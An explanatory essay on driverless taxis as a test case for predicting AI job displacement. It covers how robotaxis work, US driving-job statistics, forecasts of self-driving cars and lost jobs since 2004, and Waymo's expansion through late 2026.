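# Driverless taxis as a test case for predicting which jobs AI will displace

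## Driverless taxis, driving jobs and the idea of a reference case

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it. Passengers order one through a phone app. By 2026, robotaxis ran commercially in more than 20 cities, most of them in China and the United States, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly outlook on electric cars.

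Economists and AI researchers also use these cars as evidence about which jobs AI will displace, and when. In 2004 economists cited driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not do, but in the 2010s forecasters predicted that driving would be the first large occupation computers took over. When the cars did not arrive on schedule, driving became the usual evidence that such forecasts are too early. That conclusion is harder to draw now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas.

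### How a driverless taxi works

A robotaxi first has to detect what is around it. Most use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, but Tesla uses cameras alone. The equipment used to be very expensive. An early car from Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest US operator, was a converted Jaguar with 40 sensors that cost more than $100,000, according to the IEA. Waymo's newer cars have fewer sensors and cost around $70,000, and the Chinese company Baidu said in 2025 that its own model cost less than $30,000 to make.

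Most operators also give the car a detailed map, made in advance, of lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. The car finds its position by matching its sensor readings to the map, and can then use its sensors mainly to detect what the map lacks, such as cyclists, double-parked vans and fallen branches. Many times a second, the driving software identifies nearby objects, estimates where each will be a few seconds later, and picks a path and a speed. Engineers train much of this software on recorded driving, because nobody can write a rule for every situation on a city street.

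Each robotaxi service has an operating area, meaning the streets, hours and weather in which it is able or allowed to run. Engineers call this the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the terms, gives the examples of one feature built for freeway traffic jams and another built for a single neighborhood in good weather. A human license has no such limits. Any claim that a machine can do a taxi driver's driving therefore applies only to particular places and conditions.

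Remote assistance workers in a distant office advise a driverless car when its software cannot settle on what to do, but they do not normally steer it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who respond only when a car sends a request, and whose advice the software may reject. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty, while a city taxi driver might cover 15 or 20 miles per hour of work.

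Companies still do not disclose how often the cars need this help. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven of them in 2026 for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven declined to answer. The report argues for tighter regulation and interprets the refusals as a sign that the cars rely heavily on people. Constant help is implausible at Waymo, because 70 people cannot drive 3,000 cars at once, but occasional help can still affect safety. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Tesla's remote staff can go beyond giving advice and drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

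### Driver assistance is a different product

Robotaxis are a different kind of system from the many private cars that now steer themselves on highways. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the standard scale for distinguishing them, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The levels depend much more on who is responsible for the driving than on how capable the car is.

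At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a system that follows the car ahead and keeps its lane in a freeway jam. The IEA reports that about half of new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems. At Level 3 the person may look away but has to take the wheel back when prompted. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system that gave drivers ten seconds to take over, but dropped it from its updated model in early 2026.

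Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system does all the driving inside its operating area and gets the car to safety when something fails, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene", according to FAME's European reference entry *Level 4* (2025). A Level 5 system would do the same without being limited to an operating area, and the IEA sees no prospect of it at present.

The difference between Levels 2 and 4 matters most for employment. A Level 2 car makes driving easier but still needs a driver. Testing often falls between the two, with an employee called a safety driver sitting in the automated car, ready to take over. A taxi service that keeps safety drivers has not yet saved any labor.

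### Who drives for a living

The best official US count of the drivers who compete most directly with robotaxis is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*, updated in August 2026. This count combines taxi drivers with ride-hailing drivers, who get passengers through an app such as Uber or Lyft. The truck and delivery counts below are a year older and come from the Bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* and *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers*.

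| Occupation | Jobs | Year of count | Median yearly pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 2,235,100 | 2024 | $58,640 |
| Delivery truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 1,531,300 | 2024 | $43,950 |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 251,500 | 2025 | $37,290 |
| Taxi drivers, including ride-hailing | 204,200 | 2025 | $42,100 |

Bus drivers, most of them on school routes, hold roughly another half a million jobs. On these figures, taxi and ride-hailing drivers hold fewer than one in twenty driving jobs. Light truck drivers, who drive vehicles such as parcel vans, held 1,068,500 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Claims that self-driving vehicles will eliminate millions of jobs are therefore mainly about trucks and vans.

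The taxi row is also the least reliable in the table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes 86% of taxi drivers as self-employed, a group that includes independent contractors, as most ride-hailing drivers are. Contractors are on no company's payroll, so payroll records do not include them. Many drive a few hours a week alongside another job, or switch between two apps in one evening. The bureau counts jobs rather than people, and it is not obvious whether such a driver holds one driving job, two or none. *Taxi drivers*, a page on Data USA, a website that repackages public statistics, lists about 214,000 taxi drivers in its three largest education groups alone, more than the bureau's figure for the whole occupation.

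The pay data are worse still, because the bureau's wage survey leaves out the self-employed. The $42,100 median therefore covers only the remaining 14%, fewer than 30,000 jobs, and is no guide to what an Uber driver earns after fuel and repairs.

The same profile projects that taxi jobs will grow 12% by 2035, mostly because of demand for ride-hailing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will progress at about its historical pace, and concedes that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress became much faster. The projection therefore cannot settle whether robotaxis will displace drivers.

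### How a machine can take a task and leave the job

An occupation is a group of jobs with similar work, and a task is one piece of that work. Following a driver through a day shows why the distinction matters.

An imaginary ride-hailing driver starts at five in the morning by checking her tires, wiping down the back seat and switching on the app. Her first request is an airport run, with two suitcases to lift in and out of the trunk. Around eleven she picks up a man with a walker from a clinic, helps him into the car and later walks him to his door. In the afternoon a passenger spills coffee, and she loses twenty minutes cleaning it up. In the evening she writes down her miles.

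Machines took over some of a cab driver's tasks years ago. Drivers once needed to know the streets well, but now they mostly rely on satellite navigation. Ride-hailing apps find passengers and set fares. The occupation survived both changes, and navigation probably brought more people into it, since newcomers no longer had to learn the city first. Lane-keeping systems take over part of another task on the highway, but the driver still has to stay in the driver's seat.

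A robotaxi takes over the driving, by far the largest task of a taxi driver's day, but the other tasks remain. Airport passengers lift their own suitcases, a depot worker cleans up spilled coffee, and a passenger with a walker needs someone else's help or stays at home. Whether the driver's job survives depends on whether anybody will pay for the remaining tasks. Probably nobody will pay for help on an airport run, but somebody might on a trip to a clinic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more work for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs from older people who need rides to medical care and from people with disabilities.

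Displacement is the loss of work or earnings because a machine does what the worker did. A contract driver can be displaced without being laid off. If ride requests slow and fares fall, so that she drives eleven hours to earn what she used to earn in nine, she has been partly displaced, though an official count of jobs would still include her.

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. Researchers typically go through an occupation's tasks and judge each one, asking for instance whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which merges five outside measures and sorts occupations into four groups from low to very high exposure. The bureau says that a category is not a forecast of employment,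 wages or the chance that employers will adopt AI. It also notes that all five measures treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks and ignore bottlenecks. Helping the clinic passenger to his door is one such bottleneck, because a machine that can do everything else still cannot complete his trip.

### What makes a good reference case

A reference case is a past case used to estimate how a new one will go. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for such comparisons in the 1970s, and Kahneman later illustrated the argument with a mistake of his own. He was on a team writing a school textbook in Israel, which estimated from its own plans that it would need about two years. When asked, one member recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven years or more. The book took eight years, so the record of other teams was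 the better guide.

The method works only if the old case resembles the new one, above all in the obstacles it faced. Robotaxis had to become reliable in rare and dangerous situations, their hardware had to get cheaper, and companies had to test them and get approval city by city. Surgical robots face similar obstacles, but bookkeeping software does not, because a supplier can send it to every office on the same day and a colleague can correct its mistakes before anyone gets hurt. Driving may therefore be a good reference case for some occupations and a bad one for others, and people who generalize from driving to all jobs have not checked whether the obstacles are similar.

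A reference case also needs a known outcome, and driverless taxis provide only part of one. It is known how long they took to get from a working prototype to paid rides with no one in the driver's seat. The effect on drivers is still unclear, and even the size of the world's robotaxi fleet in 2035 is uncertain, with estimates cited by the IEA ranging from 700,000 to 3 million cars.

One case is too few for predicting which jobs AI will displace. Elevator operators kept their jobs for decades after push-button elevators existed. Bank tellers in the United States grew more numerous for years after cash machines spread, while automatic switching eliminated nearly all telephone operators. Any one of these cases would have been a badly misleading guide to the other two, and driving alone could mislead in the same way.

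There are four competing views of what driverless taxis show about automation. The first is that automation is slow, because getting from an impressive demonstration to a car that a company will send out with no one at the wheel took far longer than engineers expected, and other work will have to go through the same process. The second accepts that the wait was long but holds that it is over, so driving jobs will disappear quickly, at a pace that depends on the supply of cars and permits. The third is that driving is a poor guide to other jobs, whether it suggests fast or slow automation, because few of them combine deadly errors, special hardware and the need for permission from one city after another. The fourth is that drivers do so much besides driving that even a machine that drove perfectly would do only part of their job.

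## Forecasts of driverless cars and lost driving jobs since 2004

### The left turn across traffic

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work computers would take over and which would stay with people. They gave a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that would stay with people. The turn involved so many factors, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows.

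*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane 2005), a paper adapted from the book, sets out the reasoning. Computers follow rules, so a computer can replace a person at a task only if programmers can put the information the person uses into a form a computer can handle and express what the person does with it as rules. Some rules are deductive, as when an airport kiosk checks whether a credit card number matches a reservation. Others are inductive, meaning that people estimate them from past cases. For example, statisticians at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, used a large sample of approved mortgages to estimate how well 14 items on the application predicted a default within four years. Mortgage brokers then used the resulting formula on new applicants.

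The left turn seemed to fail both conditions. A truck driver takes in sights and sounds from the street and sidewalk and the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel, all of which are hard to turn into data. Drivers also cannot explain how they know when to go, much as a parent cannot teach a child to ride a bicycle by describing it. Levy and Murnane quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." They grouped the left turn with writing a legal brief, as tasks that nobody could reduce to rules, "at least today".

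Levy and Murnane considered machine learning, and counted neural networks among their inductive rules. But they underestimated how much computers could learn from examples, and how much engineers could simplify the problem with lasers and detailed maps.

The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished, and the best got 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). Eighteen months later five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. The desert had no oncoming traffic, so a fairer test of the left turn came in 2007, on a course DARPA built in a staged city in Victorville, California. According to DARPA, the vehicles had to merge, pass, park and negotiate intersections among other moving cars. Six of the 11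 teams finished, and the winning car, from Carnegie Mellon University, took just over four hours.

Chris Urmson, the technology director of the Carnegie Mellon team, later led Google's self-driving car project. When Google announced the project in October 2010, its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles in California, according to Fortune (2010). In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2011) compared the 2004 book with the 2010 announcement to show how much computers had surprised even careful researchers. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne cited the same reversal in 2013 when they scored occupations by their risk of computerization.

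The reversal was less complete than it sounded, because Google's cars still had people behind the wheel. In 2012 the software made the driver take over in construction zones. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that year that the cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a "safety critical intervention", and that this was not good enough. Levy and Murnane were wrong about whether a computer could learn to turn left, but truck drivers have kept their jobs for more than two decades, for largely unrelated reasons.

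### The dates that executives gave

Once Google's cars were on public roads, executives and engineers began predicting when the public would ride in driverless cars. The best-known forecasts are below, with what had happened by each forecast date.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | The public will be able to use the cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
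| Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | In 2020 Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His team aims to spare his 11-year-old son from needing a license in four and a half years | The son was old enough for a learner's permit in 2019, and few people anywhere could ride in a driverless car |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | Teslas still needed an attentive driver |
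| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Tesla had still not done it by May 2019 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | People drove nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 |
| John Zimmer, September 2016 | Private car ownership will "all but end" in major US cities by 2025 | Most households in nearly every big US city still had a car |
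| Elon Musk, 2017 | People will be able to sleep in a moving Tesla in about two years | In 2019 it was still dangerous |
| Waymo, March and May 2018 | Orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | Waymo's whole fleet was 3,000 cars in February 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas that need no human attention in 2020 | Tesla had no driverless taxis at the end of 2020 |
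| Chris Urmson, by then at Aurora, 2019 | Small deployments within five years, and 30 to 50 years until the cars are everywhere | By the end of 2024 Waymo served the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Tesla's robotaxis will be available to half the US population by the end of the year | By July 2026 Tesla had reached only a handful of cities |
| Elon Musk, December 2026 | Tesla's cars will drive unsupervised everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet due |

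Brin made his forecast on the day the governor of California came to Google to sign a law allowing tests on public roads. Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted him as saying that "you can count on one hand the number of years" until the public could use the cars. He also said that many Google employees would be trying them within a year, and about 100 did so in 2013. He was right about the employee trials, which Google could arrange itself, but the public got access three years later than he forecast.

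Urmson made the remark about his son at the end of his talk *How a driverless car sees the road* (2015). He had asked how soon the cars would arrive and first answered that it was "hard to say". The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) reports a March 2016 talk in which he said the wait might be three years or thirty, and that "it's a bit of both", because easy places would get the cars long before hard ones. In 2019 he conceded, in an interview reposted by Self Driving Cars 360, that "none of us really understood just how hard this problem was". He now expected small deployments within five years, and in an interview that June, quoted by Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he gave a range of 30 to 50 years for the cars to be everywhere. Each forecast gave a longer timeline and was more specific about place, and the small deployments he predicted in 2019 did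 happen within five years. But he overestimated the number of vehicles. Elsewhere in 2019 he spoke of tens of thousands on the road within five years, and Waymo's fleet was still far smaller than that in early 2026.

Zimmer's forecast that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021 mattered most for drivers, since it implied that they would lose most of their work for the company. He announced it in *The Third Transportation Revolution*, months after Lyft had agreed to build a network of driverless cars with General Motors. The same plan included the claim about car ownership, which Fortune (2016) reported. Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021.

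Musk has made the most forecasts, and *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, collects several of them. When Musk promised a million self-driving Teslas in 2020, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat the cars if they appeared. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be none on December 31, 2020, counting only cars that had no safety driver, took paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and ran on ordinary streets among human drivers.

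Oddly, the wait Musk predicts for full autonomy has not grown longer. He put it at two years in 2015, one year in 2019 and one year again in December 2026, when he said he was 99% confident. He turned cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning one of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). His goal of serving half the population by the end of 2025 was still far off nearly a year later, according to a German news item, *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026).

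Musk's latest forecast still starts from a better position than the others. Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) dates Tesla's first small pilot to June 2025 in Austin, and by November 2026 Tesla ran driverless taxis in five Texas cities and three in Florida. By October they had covered about 3.3 million miles in total without supervision, less than Waymo's cars were driving every week in February.

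Waymo's 2018 orders were for "up to" 82,000 vehicles, so the company could announce that number without committing itself to buy them. Its fleet eight years later was less than 4% of that figure. The orders are still a different sort of evidence, because a company that orders vehicles seems to be risking its own money, but the "up to" condition made that risk much smaller. Nissan risked about as little with its pledge, which was reported in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

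### How many jobs the forecasters expected to go

Economists made most of the forecasts of lost driving jobs, and they had less to gain from predicting an early date. Their methods differed so much that their headline figures are hard to compare.

In December 2016 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in which President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs. The economists multiplied the number of people in each driving occupation by the share of jobs they thought at risk. They chose a lower share for occupations in which drivers do a lot besides driving, such as looking after children on a school bus.

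| Occupation | Jobs | Share at risk | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
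| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

The council chose these shares by judgment. Heavy truck drivers account for more than half of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on the 80% share assigned to their jobs. If that share were 50%, the low estimate would fall from 2.2 million to about 1.7 million. The council estimated only how many existing jobs were exposed and gave no date for their loss. It stated that the figure left out any new jobs the technology might create and that the change could take years or decades.

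In 2017, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that US drivers could lose 25,000 jobs a month, or 300,000 a year, when the spread of autonomous vehicles reached its peak. They counted about 4 million driving jobs in 2014, 3.1 million of them in trucking. Eliminating all 4 million would take about 13 years at the peak rate, and longer in practice because the rate would be lower before and after the peak. News stories often repeated the monthly figure without mentioning that it applied only to the peak, which made it sound like a forecast for the near future.

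The most elaborate estimate appeared in a 2018 study for Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), a Washington group that wanted the country to use less oil and supported self-driving vehicles. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, led the study with Susan Helper, John Paul MacDuffie and Charles Carson. They modeled how quickly the vehicles might spread, how many driving jobs would be lost each year as a result, and how long displaced drivers would take to find other work. In their scenarios, automated vehicles would eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over 30 years. The effect on unemployment would peak between 2045 and 2050, adding 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points to the national rate. In a labor force of around 160 million, that is roughly 100,000 to 200,000 more people out of work.

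These small numbers are compatible with the White House's large ones. Two million jobs spread over 30 years is fewer than 70,000 a year, and most people who lose a job find another, though often a worse-paid one. An unemployment rate also doesn't measure how much a 55-year-old truck driver loses by becoming a warehouse worker. SAFE had an interest in a reassuring answer, but the figure is low mainly because it assumes slow adoption. Adoption so far has, if anything, been slower than most people expected in 2018.

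None of the three estimates has failed as Zimmer's and Musk's forecasts did. The White House gave no date, Goldman Sachs tied its figure to a peak that has not arrived, and the SAFE study put the worst of the effect in the 2040s. People who cite driving as an example of economists wrongly predicting mass unemployment usually combine the economists' totals with the executives' dates.

Robotaxis are relevant to only about a fifth of the jobs at risk in the White House table, and heavy trucks have proved harder to automate than the table's high share for them suggested. Urmson, whose company Aurora automates trucks, explained part of the reason in an interview with InsideEVs. He said a vehicle at 15 miles per hour can stop within about 15 feet, while one on the freeway needs 150 to 200 meters, and a truck may weigh 70,000 pounds. Several competitors left the field or moved abroad, and Aurora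 did not begin commercial trips without a driver until 2025.

### Paul Christiano's bet

Most forecasts in the table lack a probability, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. But in April 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put a 60% probability on self-driving ride-hailing being available in 10 US cities by July 2023. Early that year he had bet on this at even odds, and because nearly everybody he talked to disagreed, he made about a dozen similar bets.

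With a 60% chance of winning, a bet at even odds has an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar. Christiano wrote that he was giving himself very little edge and mainly wanted to put his opinion on record. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%, so he would no longer have wanted the bets.

He lost all of them. In July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified. A generous judge might have added San Francisco and Austin, for a total of three, well short of ten. In both cities Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, took riders from a waiting list, and in San Francisco it often took them only at night.

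Christiano's dozen lost bets amount to one mistake because they all depended on the same event. A skeptic who had said 10% in 2016 would have given a probability of 90% to what actually happened, while Christiano gave it 40%. The result therefore favors the skeptic by 2.25 to 1, so someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favor the skeptic with only about 69% confidence. Christiano later concluded that he should have said 30% to 40%. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%, since the technology and the rules were mature enough by 2023 that a somewhat better car could have reached ten cities in time.

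When he settled the bets in 2023, he gave even odds that within about two and a half years, or by roughly the end of January 2026, there would be 10 of the 50 largest US cities in which "a member of the public can hail a self-driving car." If the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, he put the even-odds point three and a half years away. He had first written two years and two and a half years, and changed both figures within a minute of posting, which he offered as a sign of how unstable they were.

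Whether these forecasts came true depends on what "available" means. This section counts driverless taxis as available in a city once members of the public can pay for a ride with nobody in the driver's seat in some part of it, even if the company admits them from a waiting list. Waymo began offering these rides near Phoenix in October 2020. It opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, Los Angeles in November 2024, Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025, and it started in Miami in January 2026. In February 2026 it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando and reported that it was operating in 10 markets.

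On that definition, Christiano's original condition was met about two years and seven months late. He had been 60% confident that the cars would arrive within a little over seven years, and they took almost ten. His 2023 median was off by less than a month.

Other definitions give slightly different answers. By population within city limits, Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo's San Francisco service had reached it by then, so the total is still ten. Waymo at first admitted riders only by invitation in its newest cities, so excluding invitation-only service moves the date to later in 2026. The condition about commutes is not due until early 2027, and judging it would take travel data for each city. None of this makes the 2023 forecast look bad, but one accurate median is weak evidence of skill, particularly when the forecaster revised it by half a year in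 a minute.

### Why the dates came too early

The demonstrations were real, but they were too short to show whether the cars drove as safely as people. Urmson said in his 2015 talk that human drivers in America make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, and that a self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or 1,000 per mile. To match people, it can therefore make only one serious error in about 100 million decisions. The car that won DARPA's city race in 2007 drove for about four hours, making about 144,000 decisions at that rate. A system with a hundred times as many serious errors as a human driver would still have had a good chance of finishing that race without one. People who watched the race saw a car drive itself through traffic, and could naturally conclude that little work remained.

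Solving problems also uncovered new ones. According to Urmson, Google's cars began on highways, where the software mostly had to know where the car and the other vehicles were. City streets added pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, followed by construction zones, school buses and police officers directing traffic by hand. One Google car encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road. "That last 2% is literally the killer", someone told Communications of the ACM. An engineer in 2010 could not have listed these obstacles and estimated how long each would take to solve, because some appeared only once the cars were good enough to reach them.

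One obstacle was that users watched the road less as the system improved. In 2013 Google let 100 employees from outside the project use its test cars after two hours of training, and told them to keep paying attention. One man, whose phone was running low, turned around, got a laptop and cable out of his bag and plugged the phone in while the car was doing 65 miles per hour on a freeway. Urmson concluded that gradually improving driver assistance would never produce a driverless car, and that Google had to aim for one with no human backup. Building that would take much longer than building the cars people had seen in demonstrations.

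Forecasts that treated the software as the whole problem also left out the years that permits, cheaper vehicles and depots would take.

Executives also had a financial reason to forecast early dates. Musk made his promise of a million cars at an event for investors. Hetzner (2024), in *Expert argues AI won’t lead to mass layoffs for workers anytime soon*, recalls that each car was supposed to earn its owner the equivalent of $30,000 a year in fares. An executive raising money or selling shares gains from an early date now, while the consequences of missing it come later and are usually small. If success would return twenty times the stake, a 10% chance is worth buying, so a person can invest in driverless cars while thinking that they will probably be late. The size of the investment is therefore weak evidence of what investors expected, although reporters often took it as a sign that the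 cars were close.

Headlines left out the doubt the speakers had expressed. After Urmson said the date was hard to give and joked about his son, the technology site ITPro ran its story as *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*. A year later he said the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place, and The Next Web's headline had the car "30 years away". Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought Google's forecast had slipped by 26 years in twelve months, although Urmson had said much the same thing both times.

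Christiano disputes the premise that people were wildly optimistic. Most of the experts and technology workers he asked in 2016 thought a 50% chance was too high for 2023, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He thinks the impression of a general mania comes from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Some evidence from outside his circle supports him. Fortune (2015) reported that in October 2015 most car executives were predicting that a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away, meaning 2025 or later. That forecast was only slightly too pessimistic for a service in a handful of cities, and it was right for a car that a private buyer can own and sleep in.

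Three engineers are a small sample, however, and Christiano's acquaintances may have been unusually careful. Brin and Urmson, who ran the leading project, were too optimistic, at least in public, and when Urmson admitted in 2019 that nobody had understood the difficulty, he was talking about engineers, including himself. Most likely, some engineers were cautious and others were too optimistic, and the public mostly heard from the optimists because the press reports an executive's predicted date but usually not an engineer's view that it is unrealistic.

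The skeptics also made mistakes. Brooks was right about the Teslas and that tens of thousands of driverless cars would not appear in 2020 or 2021. But he also wrote in 2019 that capable self-driving cars would probably need "all sorts of changes to infrastructure", including communication between vehicles. In 2026, however, Waymo's cars drive on streets that cities have not rebuilt for them.

By 2024, people were citing the missed forecasts for driverless cars in arguments about AI and jobs in general. That April, Marc Warner, the head of the AI consultancy Faculty, told a conference in London that fears of mass layoffs from AI were premature, and used driverless cars as evidence because they had "taken a bit longer than we expected". They had arrived later than forecast, but ten weeks after he spoke, Waymo let anyone in San Francisco order a driverless taxi.

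## What has been deployed, from Phoenix in 2020 to December 2026

Waymo runs most of the driverless taxis in the United States. In early November 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the investor research firm Sacra. Chinese companies run most of the rest of the world's fleet, and Tesla is growing quickly from a very small start. Nearly all the numbers come from the companies, which choose what to publish and when. California is the main exception, because it requires operators to report their ride counts to a regulator.

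### Waymo's cities

In early 2020, before the pandemic, Waymo's first service gave only 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the suburbs of Phoenix, and just 5 to 10% of them had nobody at the wheel. That October it opened driverless rides to the public there, in an area of about 50 square miles. Nearly four years later, it let everyone ride in a second city, San Francisco. In August 2024, more than 150,000 people were on the waiting list for the third, Los Angeles (Fortune, 2024).

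Waymo then added cities faster. It was in five metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, offering rides in Austin and Atlanta through Uber's app. It reached 10 in February 2026, when it opened several cities on the same day for the first time (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). Nashville followed in the spring, and Denver, San Diego, and Tampa brought the total to 14 on September 1 (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). At the end of October, Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) put the number at 15, but Sacra still counted 14 a few days later. The counts may differ only because of San José, which Waymo serves as part of the San Francisco Bay Area.

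The invitation-only stage in a new city lasts months. Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from its waiting list in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston before it opened the service to anyone with the app in both cities in August 2026, six months after the launch. In Nashville, the stage lasted under three months. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, the company was still inviting riders when it announced the launch.

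Waymo does not regularly publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg compiled the figures below at the time of the September launches, and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces them. Most of the figures are minimums.

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Operating area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | more than 1,200 | more than 330 |
| Los Angeles | more than 900 | more than 120 |
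| Phoenix | more than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | more than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | more than 100 |
| Miami | more than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | more than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | more than 50 | 60 |
| Houston | more than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | more than 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

More than half of the roughly 3,800 cars were in California, and the seven smallest fleets together had only a few hundred. A count of cities therefore makes the service look more widespread than it is. Houston had around 50 cars for a metropolitan area of more than seven million people. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its operating areas in five of these places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That would increase the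 roughly 1,600 square miles in the table by about 16%.

### The target of a million rides a week

In December 2025 Waymo (2025) wrote that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It had given more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024. Tekedra Mawakana, one of its two chief executives, repeated the goal in a February 2026 interview (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

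| Date | Paid rides a week | Cars | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | about 700 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | about 1,500 | 4 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | about 2,500 | 5 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | 3,000 | 6, then 10 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | | 10 |
| June 2026 | more than 500,000 | 3,500 | 11 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | about 4,000 | 14 |

The May 2024 ride figure comes from *Waymo Crosses 500,000 Weekly Paid Rides Across 10 U.S. Cities* (2026), published by The Machine Herald, an automated news site that cites TechCrunch. The December 2025 figure comes from Sacra, and the June figures come from Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*. The apparent fall between December and February is probably not real, since Waymo tends to announce when it passes a round number and then repeat that number for months.

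Waymo has now repeated the figure of 500,000 rides a week for more than half a year. Alphabet's chief executive reported in his first-quarter remarks that Waymo had passed that level and had doubled its rides in less than a year (Pichai 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). His remarks three months later mentioned Waymo's new vehicle but gave no ride figure (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The forecasting company FutureSearch found no weekly figure in the October call either, and on November 17 a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million trips each week".

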